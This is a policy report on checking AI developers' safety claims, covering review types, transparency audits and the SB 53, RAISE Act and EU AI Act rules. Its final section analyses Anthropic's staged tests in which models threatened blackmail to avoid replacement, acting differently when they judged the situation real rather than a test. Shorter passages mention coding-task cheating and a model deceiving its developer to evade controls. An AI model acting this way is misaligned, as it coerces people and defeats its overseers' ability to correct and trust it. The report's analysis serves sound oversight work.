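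Critics can also notice when a check was not carried out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have asked for an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

Most of these checks are faster than journal review and give the examiner more access, but the developer often has more control over them.

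| Check | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner sees | Who controls the published result | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journal review | The editor | The manuscript, and sometimes the data | The authors, once the editor accepts the paper; the reviews often stay private | Six months to two years |
| Outside test for a system card | The developer | An unreleased model, not always the final version | The developer, unless the tester publishes separately | Often days or weeks |
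| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The unredacted report and answers to questions | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions and veto | One to two months |
| Government test | The government | Released models, and unreleased ones if the developer agrees or the law compels it | The government | A week to several months |
| Public criticism | Nobody | Whatever is public | The critic | Hours to years |

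### How complete are the reports?

An examiner can do little with a report that omits how the developer ran its tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), including Chris Painter of METR, proposed a voluntary reporting standard, STREAM, for tests of whether models can help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it explain what danger a test relates to, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people did on the same tasks.

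Two audits suggest that many companies disclose far less than that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, from training data to risks. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but an average of 40 is still low.

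*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI agents. For 25 of them, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 it had published nothing about outside testing. Only four had their own system card. Some of the others run on models that have cards, but an agent that can send emails or run code may cause harm that a test of the model alone would miss. The researchers didn't rerun the companies' tests, so these numbers measure disclosure and don't show how many of the published results could be reproduced.

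*Reproducibility* (2025), a preprint, proposes that governments demand higher standards from AI researchers. It recommends three practices from other sciences: larger samples, publication of negative results, and preregistration, in which researchers commit to a method before seeing the results. All three would help with the problems described above. For example, Anthropic could have surveyed more than 16 people and committed in advance to how it would treat unclear answers.

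Complete reproducibility is harder to demand when the company has withdrawn the model or never released it. A government could instead make developers keep the tested version of the model and the logs for a few years, so that an inspector could rerun a disputed test. California already has a similar rule for redactions, which requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years.

### What the law requires

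SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which exceed its compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it may report that none did.

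The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

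New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the wording. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The EU relies more on reports to the regulator than on publication.

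| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public documents | Risk framework; summaries of risk assessments with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk |
| Documents for the government | Summaries of risk from the company's internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, a framework and model reports |
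| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one happened | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
| Punishable statements | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk, its management or the developer's compliance with its own framework | The same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request |
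| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Both states also require a report to the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue at most 0.01% of that revenue per violation, while the EU could fine it up to 3%. Late amendments to SB 53 cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of internal use confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only large developers can be fined, and only the Attorney General can sue. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for doing so.

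These laws mainly deter deliberate deception, whereas a good reviewer also catches honest mistakes. Many errors in a system card would go unpunished because both states exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's miscount of one survey answer would probably be exempt, and might not count as material. Its wrong figures for how often Opus 4 cheated on coding tasks probably weren't about catastrophic risk.

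Even the Hugging Face break-in may not count as a reportable incident under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025). Most categories require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for tests designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills at the time, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies. Incident reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so the public will get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

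California's Attorney General doesn't appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 yet, though it could be investigating without the public knowing. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but didn't say which companies had received them (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By 24 November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

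None of these accounts mentions a fine. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", which means much of its checking will happen in private. But it can also fine companies that give incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

### Three questions for officials

Officials can do one check themselves by asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest this check in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief.

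Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Extending the claim to other sciences would take more evidence, since GPQA doesn't cover medicine or engineering. The score does little to support a claim of general reasoning, which would also need tests such as logic puzzles and philosophical argument.

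The same questions apply to a claim politicians might well make: "AI models blackmail people to avoid being shut down." The evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 and the company's June 2025 follow-up.

| What the sentence claims | What Anthropic tested | Do they match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AI models" do this | 16 leading models of the time | Fairly well for mid-2025, but not for later models |
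| They "blackmail people" | Whether a model threatened a fictional engineer when it had few other options | Only for staged scenarios like this one |
| They do it "to avoid being shut down" | Whether threats became rarer when nobody planned to replace the model | Partly |

The claim about motive has better support than critics of the experiment might expect. In the follow-up, models made threats even when their replacement would have had the same goals. They almost never did when they faced no replacement and their goals didn't conflict with the company's. The prospect of replacement therefore seems to have caused many of the threats. But that doesn't show that the models want to survive as a person does, since they might have been trying to finish their assigned task or acting out a familiar story.

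Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. However, Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't control what it believed, so something else could explain part of the difference.

A more accurate sentence would be "In staged tests in 2025 that left them few other options, models from several companies often threatened blackmail when they faced replacement." At 22 words, it is short enough for even a three-minute speech.
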